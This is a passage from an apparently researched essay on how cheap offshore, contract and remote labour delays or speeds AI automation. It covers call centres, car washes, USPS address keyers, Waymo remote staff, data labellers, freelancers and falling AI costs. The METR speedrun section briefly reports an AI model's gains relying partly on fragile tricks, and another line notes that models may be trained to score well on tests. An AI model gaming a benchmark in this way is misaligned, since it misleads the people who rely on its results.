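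The maintenance cost per query depends heavily on scale. A team of engineers that costs $1 million a year adds $1 to the cost of each query if the AI resolves a million queries a year, and 10 cents if it resolves ten million. Gartner could therefore be right about a mid-sized retailer but wrong about a large bank or a vendor that serves hundreds of retailers.

Gartner's point about harder queries may also mean less than it seems. Suppose AI resolves a thousand easy queries at 50 cents each, and a firm then gives it a thousand hard ones at $5.50 each. The average cost rises to $3, although no query has become more expensive. The hard queries would take a person longer too, so an offshore agent's cost for them would also be above average. If AI did cost too much for the hard queries, the firm could send only those to Manila, since the higher average would give it no reason to move the easy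 ones back to people.

Swankie (2026), in *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback*, summarises the published objection to the forecast, a commentary by the customer service company Sabio. Sabio points out that the forecast contradicts many of Gartner's earlier ones, and blames high costs on vendors who charge by the amount of computing used and so have no reason to economise. It recommends paying only for queries that stay resolved, and it sells contracts of this kind.

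Such a contract gives the vendor a reason to cut waste and moves the cost of failed attempts from the client to the vendor, but it doesn't make computing cheaper. If a resolved query costs the vendor $3, the vendor will eventually have to charge at least $3.

Call centres also keep human agents for reasons other than cost. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* expects many contact centres to automate less than forecasters project, because a mistake could create legal or financial liability or because the AI can't connect to the records it needs. The LessWrong essay adds that customers strongly prefer people, and that a few well-known companies fired their call-centre staff and soon rehired them. These obstacles would remain even if agents' pay doubled. Some of the jobs in Manila that seem to show cheap labour holding back automation would therefore exist even if labour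 were expensive, at least until AI became more reliable, though they might be in the United States instead.

### AI that makes offshore workers cheaper

AI also helps the call-centre agents it competes with. AI assistants can suggest replies on their screens during conversations. Translation software lets them serve customers whose language they don't speak, and accent conversion changes how they sound to callers.

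In the best-known measurement, which The Straits Times cites, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support agents with an on-screen AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, which matters because the industry has so many new staff. Annual staff turnover in American contact centres is 30 to 45 per cent.

A 15 per cent productivity gain delays full automation only briefly. It lowers the agent's cost per query by 13 per cent, not counting the cost of the assistant. If the cost of AI halves every 12 months, it falls by the same 13 per cent in about two and a half months. Firms can also give the assistant to their domestic staff, in which case offshore workers gain no advantage over them.

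Translation could matter much more, because it changes which workers a firm can hire. Suppose a French insurer can hire only French speakers, and the cheapest suitable ones earn a third of French pay. If translation lets it hire in a country where people earn an eighth of French pay, the wage ratio rises from 3 to 8. AI then takes another 17 months to break even, again assuming its cost halves every 12 months.

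Some evidence suggests that language barriers greatly reduce trade. Earlier work by Brynjolfsson, described in Fortune, found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that the same thing may now be happening with labour, which would help explain why offshore hiring has held up since ChatGPT appeared. But the eBay study measured sales of goods, and translating a listing is much easier than translating for a customer who is arguing about an insurance claim.

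These tools reduce what Acemoglu and colleagues call τ, the extra labour that distance requires. If better translation and clearer speech cut τ from 1.5 to 1.2, offshore work becomes 20 per cent cheaper and break-even comes about four months later. These gains come only once, while the cost of AI can keep falling. An AI system that understands a caller well enough to translate a complicated complaint may also be close to handling it.

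### If the United States restricts offshore call centres

American politicians may end offshoring, or at least make it more expensive. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill would require companies to give notice before moving call-centre work abroad, list those that move it on a public register and cut them off from federal grants (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, has also proposed ways to bring the work back.

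The effect of restricting offshoring on automation depends on what AI costs compared with both groups of workers. Suppose a query costs $5 with an American agent, $1 with a Filipino agent and $2 with AI. The firm sends it to the Philippines. If a law forbids that, the firm will use AI, which is $3 cheaper than the American. The restriction ends Filipino jobs, creates no American ones and brings automation forward by the whole delay that cheap labour had provided. If the wage ratio is 5 and AI's cost halves every 12 months, that delay is 28 months from the point at which AI costs the same as the American.

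Restrictions that only raise the price of offshoring would have a smaller effect. If they made Filipino agents 25 per cent more expensive, break-even would come about four months sooner. Losing federal grants, by contrast, would cost some companies a great deal and others nothing, however many calls they sent abroad.

When the bracero programme ended, tomato growers bought harvesters, lettuce growers produced less, and American farm workers saw no measurable benefit. If offshoring were restricted, companies would probably automate routine call-centre queries, as tomato growers automated harvesting. For difficult queries, they might hire Americans or let customers wait longer.

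Gartner expects laws that guarantee customers access to a person, and predicts that these will raise the number of queries handled by people by 30 per cent by 2028. If the laws also required that person to be American, some offshored call-centre jobs would return to the United States. Companies would then have a strong reason to build AI good enough that few callers asked for a person.

Firms may react before any law passes. Punongbayan thinks the threat of a law alone could lead American clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines, and argues that researchers should study this separately from automation. The two could be connected if clients spend the money on automation while they wait. But if American companies hired fewer Filipino agents, the downward pressure on pay in Manila might give British or Australian companies less reason to automate.

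## Contract and remote workers who replace, support or train machines

Contract and remote workers can slow automation or speed it up, depending on what firms hire them to do. Some do work that a machine would otherwise do. Offshore call-centre agents, for example, compete with AI for the same queries, so their low pay tends to slow its adoption. Others handle the cases that a machine gets wrong, which lets a firm use the machine before it is fully reliable. A third group produces the examples that AI systems learn from.

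### Hand car washes in Britain

Cheap labour usually delays the adoption of new machines, but in Britain it reduced the use of one that was already common, the automatic car wash. After garages had installed the machines, thousands of small businesses opened where people, many of them migrants from eastern Europe, wash cars by hand. The Petrol Retailers Association, which represents garage owners, complained that the number of car-washing machines had more than halved in 15 years, according to Erpecnews Live's *Eastern Europeans clean up in the UK*.

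Nobody knows exactly how many hand car washes there are. *Work in Britain's Informal Economy* (Clark and Colling, 2018) puts the number at over 10,000. The trade magazine Forecourt Trader gives the same figure and counts 7,000 mechanical washes. It estimates that hand washes clean more than 110 million cars a year and mechanical washes 45 million, or about 30 cars a day at each hand wash and 18 at each mechanical wash. But the Responsible Car Wash Scheme's Home Office-funded *Car Wash Code of Practice Project Report* estimates that there are only about 5,000 hand washes. If that is right, either each hand wash cleans about 60 cars a day or the magazine's estimate of cars cleaned by hand is too high.

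Part of the price advantage comes from breaking the law. Garage owners, who compete with hand car washes, say that many of these businesses pay workers in cash, charge no VAT and keep no accounts, costing the Treasury at least £200 million a year. Nottingham Trent University's *Can Hand Car Washes Be Improved* also describes operators who pay less than the minimum wage or falsely treat their workers as self-employed, and a smaller number who have committed forced labour offences. Clark et al. call these practices "informalization", to distinguish them from casual work that is insecure but lawful.

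Suppose, for illustration, that washing a car takes 40 minutes of labour in total and that a machine does it for £3. At £6.50 an hour, the British minimum wage in late 2014, the labour costs £4.33 and the machine is cheaper. At £3 an hour, the labour costs £2 and the hand wash is cheaper. Enforcing the minimum wage would then bring the machines back, much as the end of the bracero programme brought in tomato harvesters. So far enforcement has been weak. Nottingham Trent University researchers found that the sites had been operating for more than nine years on average, often in plain view. Some drivers may also prefer a hand wash because people clean the wheels and interior, and those drivers might stay even if prices rose.

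A garage that already owns a machine has to cover only its running costs, so hand washes probably displaced machines either by taking so many customers that the machines stood idle, or when machines wore out and garages chose not to replace them. AI is less likely to be displaced in this way. A set of rollers presumably costs about the same from year to year, so a cheap worker can undercut it indefinitely, while the cost of AI keeps falling.

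### The people who read addresses for the US Postal Service

Contract workers had a very different effect on mail sorting. In the 1990s the US Postal Service used scanners to read the address on each letter and print a barcode, so that machines could sort the letter for the rest of its journey. The scanners could read fewer than half the addresses. For the rest, the machine sent a picture to a *remote encoding centre*, where a keyer typed in enough of the address to produce a barcode. This took about five seconds and kept the letter in the automated system.

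The Postal Service first gave this work to contractors. After a union grievance it took the work in-house, and agreed with the union that temporary staff on lower pay and limited benefits would work 70 per cent of the hours. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by the congressional audit office, found that keying 1,000 images cost $26.61 at the contractors' sites and $28.18 at the Postal Service's own, or just under 3 cents a letter.

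GAO also reported that the Postal Service expected an annual return on its investment in the system of 35.7 per cent with contractors, 20.6 per cent with the agreed mix of staff, and 8 per cent if permanent employees did all the keying. Cheap labour made automated sorting more profitable because the keyers' pay was part of the system's running cost. With permanent staff alone, the Postal Service might have decided that scanners which failed on half the mail weren't worth supporting yet.

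In 1991 the Postal Service expected to phase out the keyers eventually as scanners improved. By 1995 it had dropped this plan and expected to open up to 75 remote encoding centres. It opened 55 and began closing them in 1999. It had closed 30 by the end of 2001, according to USPS's *Remote Encoding Centers*. The figures in the table come from the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the Remote Encoding Center Network Consolidation Process* (2008), The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), the letter carriers' magazine The Postal Record (2022) and USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

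| Year | Centres | Workers | Images a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, late 1990s | 55 | About 32,000 | 19 to 24 billion |
| 1999 | 55 | 30,200 | – |
| 2007 | 8 | 5,865 | – |
| 2015 | 1 | Over 1,600 | 2 billion |
| 2022 | 1 | About 870 | About 1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | Over 730 | About 0.8 billion |

The number of keyers fell by 81 per cent between 1999 and 2007, but the network's operating costs fell by 41 per cent. The headcounts may exaggerate the decline because they come from December, when the centres hired the most people. The keyers had also taken on new work, such as large envelopes, parcels and change-of-address forms. The centres closed partly because scanners improved and partly because Americans were sending far fewer handwritten letters.

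The remaining jobs have lasted much longer than planned. When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, the Postal Service expected to need it for ten years. It was still open thirty years later, even though machines could by then read about 99 per cent of addresses.

The keyers' low cost probably did little to delay better scanners at the peak. With 24 billion images a year at 2.8 cents each, a scanner that cut the number by 1 per cent would have saved nearly $7 million a year. At the 2024 volume, the same improvement would save about $240,000 at 1995 costs. As scanners improve, each further improvement saves less money, so a small group of workers can keep their jobs long after automation has taken nearly all of the work. Changing the task can also eliminate these last jobs. According to The Postal Record, managers from Canada Post visited the centre to see how it worked, and decided to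 make customers print their addresses instead.

### Remote staff behind driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses remote workers in a similar way. When a car can't interpret something, it sends a question to a worker, who looks at the camera images and replies.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that its remote assistance workers answer specific requests, which the car's software can reject, and don't drive. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. A specialist team in the United States deals with crashes and the emergency services. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped car.

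Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much human work remains. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, they spend about 200,000 hours a week driving. The remote staff therefore work about 6 per cent as many hours as human drivers would, even counting the time they spend waiting for a request. (This leaves out the people who clean, charge and recover the cars.)

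About half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and Waymo has told the Senate that it has staff in the Philippines. If an American agent costs $30 an hour and a Filipino one $6, an all-American team would cost about 88 cents a ride and an all-Filipino team about 18 cents. That difference is now too small to decide whether a driverless taxi makes money. If the cars needed ten times as much help, the costs would be $8.80 and $1.80 a ride, and the difference would matter far more. Cheap remote labour is therefore most useful to a firm that wants to start early with an unreliable system.

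Once the system is running, the same workers reduce the pressure to automate it fully. On these figures, removing the remaining remote staff would save Waymo at most 88 cents a ride, and would require cars that are reliable in even the rarest and strangest situations. Safety might be a stronger reason than cost to remove remote staff. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The incident also counts against Waymo's assurance that its software can reject bad advice.

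All seven driverless-car companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often people step in. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the cars are becoming more independent or the companies are hiring more help. The same problem affects other services that look automatic. One Kenyan freelancer described an earlier job transcribing voicemails for clients in the United States, and the callers may well have thought software was doing it.

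### Workers who train the machines

Latif (2026) interviewed that freelancer and 19 other people in Nairobi for *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*. Latif notes that leading AI developers depend on freelancers and outsourcing staff in Kenya, the Philippines and India to prepare their training data.

Some workers label data by pairing an input with the right answer, such as a picture of an envelope with its postcode. Others demonstrate a whole job, for instance by writing a good reply to an angry customer, and developers train the model to imitate them. Workers also correct a model's answers or choose the better of two, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. A web developer whom Latif calls Marvin said that the platform Freelancer was hiring many Kenyans to pick the best responses in Swahili. Marvin welcomed the work but expected that "we are going to be,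 at some point, replaced".

If a worker's decision on an insurance claim becomes training data, it can help a model settle many more claims. Low pay makes such data cheap, which brings automation closer, but low pay also reduces the money that automation saves.

For example, a firm might need 100,000 claims processed by people to train a system that then costs $1 a claim to run. Domestic staff would produce these examples for $1 million at $10 a claim, and offshore workers would produce them for $200,000 at $2 a claim. If the system trained on the offshore workers' examples replaces those workers, the firm saves $1 a claim and recovers the $200,000 after 200,000 claims. If it replaces the domestic staff, the firm saves $9 a claim and recovers the money after about 22,000 claims. The firm therefore has more to gain from using cheap workers' examples to replace expensive workers than to replace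 the people who made them.

People who support a machine can also end up training it. Each time a keyer deciphers an address or a remote agent helps a driverless car, the firm gets a record of a problem the machine couldn't solve and how a person solved it. The Salt Lake City keyers have also tagged images for AI, according to The Postal Record. But as a system improves, the remaining failures become rarer and less alike, so training on one helps less with the next. This may be another reason the last few support jobs last so long.

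### What has happened to freelancers

Freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr are a good place to look for early replacement of workers by AI, because clients there buy small, well-defined pieces of work delivered online. The best evidence on what clients have done is Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026). Stevens works at the expense-management company Ramp and could see what thousands of businesses paid to freelance platforms and to OpenAI and Anthropic.

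Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the businesses that had bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none three years later.

These totals could reflect two unrelated trends, so Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT appeared with firms that had used them little. The heavy users cut their freelance spending more and adopted AI sooner. Among the heaviest users, each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with only 3 cents of added AI spending. The figure for a middle group was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two.

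The 3-cent figure probably understates what AI costs, because it leaves out AI from Google and Microsoft and the pay of any staff who use or maintain the AI. The comparison may also overstate how much freelance spending AI replaced. A firm that spent unusually heavily on freelancers in early 2022 may just have had a big project, and its spending would then have fallen anyway. Stevens reports that the heaviest users had spent even more in late 2021, which is a sign that this may have happened. If AI caused only half of their cuts, they spent 6 cents on AI for each dollar it replaced, rather than 3.

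Stevens doesn't separate freelancers by pay or country, which is the biggest gap for the question of cheap labour. The firms may have dropped designers in Chicago who charged $80 an hour and kept typists in Nairobi who charged $5, or the reverse.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI has replaced a substantial amount of routine freelance work, with translation among the more exposed fields, while some technical work has gained. It also notes that freelance platforms are a small part of the labour market and reveal little about what happens inside firms and teams.

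*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by OpenAI and Upwork, reports more encouraging results. The tasks people commonly do with ChatGPT are not consistently the ones declining on Upwork, and clients offer about 52 per cent more for AI-related projects than for others of the same kind. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers complement each other. Larger budgets are also compatible with Stevens's results, because total spending can fall while the remaining projects get bigger. If the average budget rose by half and the number of projects fell by half, freelancers as a group would earn a quarter less.

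### Does low pay protect freelancers in Kenya?

In a section on the "delayed onset" of automation, Latif applies the break-even argument to freelancers, counting the risk of mistakes as part of AI's cost. Latif concludes that the full effect of automation won't appear while platform labour stays cheap.

Latif gives no prices to test this. Latif instead used GPT-4 to help score how easily AI could do the tasks in four kinds of freelance work, and compared the scores with a survey of 52 freelancers. Software developers scored as the most vulnerable and writers as the least, yet writers were the most worried about losing work. Average concern was moderate, and 79 per cent of those surveyed thought they could probably or definitely move to other work if AI took over part of theirs.

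Low pay is only one possible reason for this calm. Latif also mentions unreliable AI tools and employers who gave people other tasks. One customer service worker, whom Latif calls Sierra, worked remotely for an American company and moved to back-office work when it automated its replies to customers. The AI passed on customers' requests, but someone still had to carry them out. The survey also dates from the first seven months of 2024, when AI could do much less.

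### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows the change since then most clearly. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

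Stevens's spending data end just before the index appeared, when AI could complete hardly any whole projects. Firms that had stopped buying freelance work by then can't have been handing many such projects to AI agents. More likely, their own staff were using chatbots to write blog posts or fix code, or the firms had cut back for other reasons. If staff were doing the work with chatbots, freelancers lost work to employees with AI well before AI could replace freelancers outright.

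A success rate of 41.3 per cent can be enough to make AI worth trying first. Suppose an AI attempt and a review of the result together cost $30, and a firm hires a freelancer for $200 whenever the AI fails. Trying AI first then costs $30 plus 58.7 per cent of $200, or about $147 on average, which is $53 less than hiring the freelancer from the start. At the old success rate of 2.5 per cent, it would have cost $225 on average, which is $25 more than the freelancer alone.

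If the freelancer charges $50, trying AI first costs about $59 on average, so it is cheaper for the firm to go straight to the freelancer. AI is worth trying when its success rate is higher than the cost of the attempt and review divided by the freelancer's price. That is 15 per cent for the $200 freelancer and 60 per cent for the $50 one. A client who can tell in advance which projects suit AI will do better than this. Low pay therefore gives some protection, as Latif argues, but in this example a rise in the success rate from 41 to just over 60 per cent would end it. The best score had risen by almost 39 points in 13 months.

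### Why firms can cut contract work faster

Ramp (2026) argues that AI affects freelancers first because their clients owe no severance pay, follow no formal process and can let contracts run out. Freelance work also comes in separate tasks that need little knowledge of the firm, which suits AI well.

The postal centre closures show the difference within a single workplace. When the Wichita centre closed in 2013, it had 797 workers. The 380 not covered by a union agreement lost their jobs, and the Postal Service found other posts for the rest (announced in KMAN's *Postal Service Closing Encoding Center*, 2013). At Glendale, 227 permanent employees moved to other postal jobs, while 500 part-time temporary workers got advice on finding new work, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center*. The inspector general thought the closures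 had gone smoothly partly because about 70 per cent of the keyers were temporary. The Postal Service had also planned the centres as temporary, and the work could be done anywhere.

The cost of dismissing employees delays their replacement by AI, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an employee costs $4,000 a month and is owed $12,000 in severance. A firm that wants to recover the severance within a year will wait until AI can do the job for $3,000 a month. It would replace a freelancer who costs the same as soon as AI cost less than $4,000. If the cost of AI halves every 12 months, it falls from $4,000 to $3,000 in about five months.

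The difference is larger when AI can do only part of a job. A client can buy 30 per cent less freelance work as soon as AI can do 30 per cent of it. A firm with one full-time clerk still has to pay the whole salary, and saves money only if it has other work for the clerk. Mississippi planters similarly kept workers all year to have them for the harvest.

Clients can also hire freelancers back quickly if AI disappoints them. Theo, a web developer whom Latif interviewed in March 2024, said writing work had dropped at first, but that most clients who tried AI had found problems with the quality of its output and still needed people to edit and correct it. By the end of September, Theo was struggling to find web development work and thinking of switching to video editing.

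## What AI work costs against the cheapest human workers

In the delay formula, t = h × log₂(r), how long a low wage protects a worker depends mostly on h, the time AI's cost takes to halve. Different measurements of h range from about three months to well over a year, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as the price of AI.

### Why token prices mislead

AI developers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median list price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later, a 60-fold fall. But firms care about the cost per result, and newer models often use far more tokens to produce one because they reason at length before answering. At $0.50 per million tokens, a 60,000-token answer costs 3 cents, the same as a 1,000-token answer at $30 per million.

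The cost of a task can also fall while token prices rise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get 27 per cent of them right. By December GPT-5.2, on a setting that limits its reasoning, needed about 5 million. The total cost fell to roughly a third, even though each token cost about three times as much.

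*Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) shows both effects on the same 50 questions about electronic circuits. In June 2026, the cheapest model that could score 90 per cent cost $79.33 to run through the whole test three times. By November, a model could do it for $4.77, a 17-fold fall in five months. But the paper also found that correct answers to the same question cost more from newer models than from older ones, because answers grew longer faster than token prices fell.

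These findings are compatible. A firm gets the 17-fold saving if it uses the cheapest model good enough for the job, but it may save nothing if it sends all its work to the latest model.

### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The fairest way to measure h is to fix a level of performance and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) did this for five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average, halving every 3.2 months. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

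The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The slower rate is probably the better guide for routine office work, since AI has been able to do much of it for some time.

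Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, even after counting the tokens each model used. They attribute about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, 1.3-fold to better hardware, and part of the rest to competition between developers. The figure for algorithms is uncertain because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, it comes from two tests and a few open models over a short period. The figure matters because with better hardware alone, prices would halve every 32 months, close to what Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computer vision.

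Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's ability, and found that the price per token at a given level of ability fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. All of the fall came in 2025.

| What the researchers measured | Fall in a year | Halving time |
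|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| The same, two years after a model first reached the score | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Cost of running a test at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Price per token at a fixed ability, all models on sale (Zhu) | 40 per cent | 16 months |

Zhu's index averages over the whole market, including models that no cost-conscious buyer would choose. This explains at most part of the gap, because the prices of the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data also fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year. An index of token prices also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, like those on FrontierMath. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task too, but could not establish that it had fallen. The token counts used for this all date from the summer of 2026, so they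 can't show how much models had reduced the number of tokens they use per task.

Halving times of three to six months therefore look more realistic than 16 months for a firm that shops around. But all of these figures come from tests, which developers may train models to do well on. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle in use than their scores suggest.

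### Are the best agents becoming more expensive?

Firms may need abilities that only the newest models have. The research organisation METR measures these abilities in software work by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially*, whether developers were achieving this growth partly by spending more and more on each task.

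Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to think so, since they found that the cost of running the best available models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. But a task that takes a person eight hours should cost more than one that takes ten minutes, so Ord looked at the hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it.

Ord used a METR chart that shows how a model's time horizon grows as spending per task rises. For people the line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. For AI models the curve flattens, and beyond some point more spending barely lengthens the time horizon. On each model's curve, Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", where handling tasks 1 per cent longer costs 10 per cent more.

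The results cover models from 2025 and earlier. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour, while the AI models at their sweet spots cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs were far higher near the models' limits, at $13 for Grok 4, about $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 to reach its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour.

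Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that the use of AI agents would increasingly lag behind what they could do. He acknowledged that the chart covered only a few models, and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from those of an older, expensive one, so their true costs may have been several times lower.

Epoch AI replied that every model on the chart was among the best when it came out, so the chart doesn't show how quickly other models make the same ability cheaper. Suppose an AI can do a new kind of task, but at ten times the cost of an American worker. If its cost falls tenfold a year, it matches the American after a year and a worker who costs a twelfth as much about 13 months after that. So even if Ord is right about new abilities, high initial costs may delay their use by only a year or two.

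A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, with more models, disputes that the hourly cost of AI work is rising. It divides the AI's cost by the human cost for each task that a model completed successfully and that was about as long as the model's time horizon. The median ratio was roughly 3 per cent for recent leading models and had not risen as horizons grew.

The reanalysis then sets a spending limit and counts a task as affordable only if the model has at least a 50% chance of completing it within that limit. The length of such tasks doubled about every three months, both with no limit and with a limit of 1/32 of the human cost.

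The two analyses disagree because they divide different costs by the length of the task. Ord divides the budget a model needs to reach a given time horizon by that horizon. But the horizon also depends on the model's successes at much longer tasks, so the budget has to cover those too. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. The reanalysis is more useful for most deployment decisions, because a firm pays for what a model uses on the task, not for the most it could have used.

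However, its 3 per cent figure probably understates the total cost, because models tend to succeed on the tasks that are easy for them, which are also the cheap ones. The figure also excludes the time someone needs to check the result.

### What a limit of 1/32 means for offshore workers

The human costs in METR's data are those of skilled workers. At 1/32 of Ord's $120 an hour, AI's computing would cost $3.75, which is less than the $10 an hour for a developer abroad who earned a twelfth as much as an American. But the AI fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, which doubles the computing cost per success to as much as $7.50, and someone has to check every attempt to find the failures.

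Not much room is left for checking. If the firm spends up to its limit on every attempt, AI beats the offshore worker only if the checking share stays below these values:

| Wage ratio r | Domestic staff check | Offshore staff check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 7% | 34% |
| 12 | 1% | 12.5% |

The AI succeeds more often on shorter tasks. If it almost never failed, the limits for r = 12 would rise to 5 per cent with domestic checkers and 62.5 per cent with offshore ones. Computing alone already costs less than the cheapest workers, so most of their remaining protection comes from unreliable AI and expensive checking.

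This applies to software work and may not apply to call centres. The lowest-paid Filipino agents earn about $1.50 an hour, below the $3.75 limit. A password reset probably takes much less computing per hour of human work than a programming task does, but METR's data can't confirm it.

On broader professional work, failed attempts can add a lot to the cost of using AI. The Agents' Last Exam, from a team at Berkeley, tests AI on more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, GPT-5.5 passed 24 per cent at an average of $3.80 a task, and Claude Fable 5 passed 22 per cent at $15.70. The pass rates were close, but counting failed attempts, each pass cost about $16 with GPT-5.5 and $71 with Fable 5, before the cost of any checking.

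Developers have released better models since, but success on tests still doesn't guarantee acceptable work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Until a model does, the cost per accepted task has to include a person's time to finish the job.

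### An optimisation contest between people and AI

METR (2026) has also compared people and AI in dollars. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the two achieve equal results on the same problem. AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and people achieve more on larger ones.

METR estimated the cost of human labour in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked two leading contributors how long their improvements had taken them, and had an AI model estimate the hours behind the rest. From these figures, METR estimated that each 1 per cent of extra speed took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

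Six AI models then worked alone on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and experiments. METR reran their solutions many times because training times vary by chance, so a lucky run can look like progress. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, achieved nothing. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The best model, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. People with $10,000 would have made it 4 per cent faster at METR's rate. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain, because the rest came from tricks too fragile to be useful.

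METR also recalculated the results for different human costs. If people could deliver a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would drop from $3,300 to $120. Equally skilled researchers at $60 an hour instead of $150 would have the same effect. A 2.5-fold drop in wages would thus remove nearly all of the AI's advantage, because its gains flatten out early. Such researchers may be hard to find, though, since ten contributors account for 90 per cent of the total speedup.

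Routine office work differs from this contest in ways that mostly favour AI. In the contest, an agent that has found the easy improvements has only hard ones left, and running it again mostly finds the same improvements. Insurance claims don't get harder as more are settled, so if AI can settle one for less than a clerk, it can probably settle a thousand similar ones for less too. Experiments also made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs in the contest, and settling a claim doesn't require any.

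AI's mistakes are harder to catch in office work than in a speedrun, where anyone can check a record by running the code. A wrongly rejected claim, for example, may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

### When the AI bill is larger than the salary

METR's agents could spend $10,000 in five days, more than the $6,000 that a researcher on $150 an hour would cost for a 40-hour week. In 2026, Flight reported unexpectedly large AI bills, and an executive at an outsourcing firm said that for some of the firm's work, AI cost more than the labour it was meant to save.

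A company can run up a large AI bill either because AI is expensive or because its staff use a lot of it, so these reports don't by themselves show that human labour will remain cheaper.

Suppose a firm pays an American programmer $10,000 a month and spends $12,000 a month on AI agents that the programmer supervises. If the agents do as much work as one more programmer would, hiring another American would be cheaper. If they do as much as four, the AI costs $3,000 per programmer's worth of monthly output, which is less than a third of the American salary even though the total AI bill is larger than that salary. An offshore programmer at a fifth of American pay would still be cheaper, at $2,000.

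The firm might also be buying work it would never have paid a person to do, such as testing every small change to its software in twenty ways. In that case the AI replaces nobody, however large the bill. A finance director might reasonably cut the spending as wasteful, but that wouldn't create a job for a cheaper worker.

We can learn about replacement from such a report only if it includes how much acceptable work the money bought and what people would have charged for the part the firm needed. The reports rarely include either. They do suggest that firms often start with the most capable models and look for cheaper ones only after seeing the bill. While firms do this, they miss much of the fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured, and human workers keep their advantage somewhat longer.

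### An estimate for customer queries

For routine customer queries, most of the numbers in the delay formula now have measured values. American call-centre workers cost between 1.5 and 12 times as much as Filipino ones, and the time it takes for the cost of AI to halve is between 3.2 and 16 months. The last column adds the time American staff spend checking the AI's work, at 5 per cent of the time a person would need to handle the whole query.

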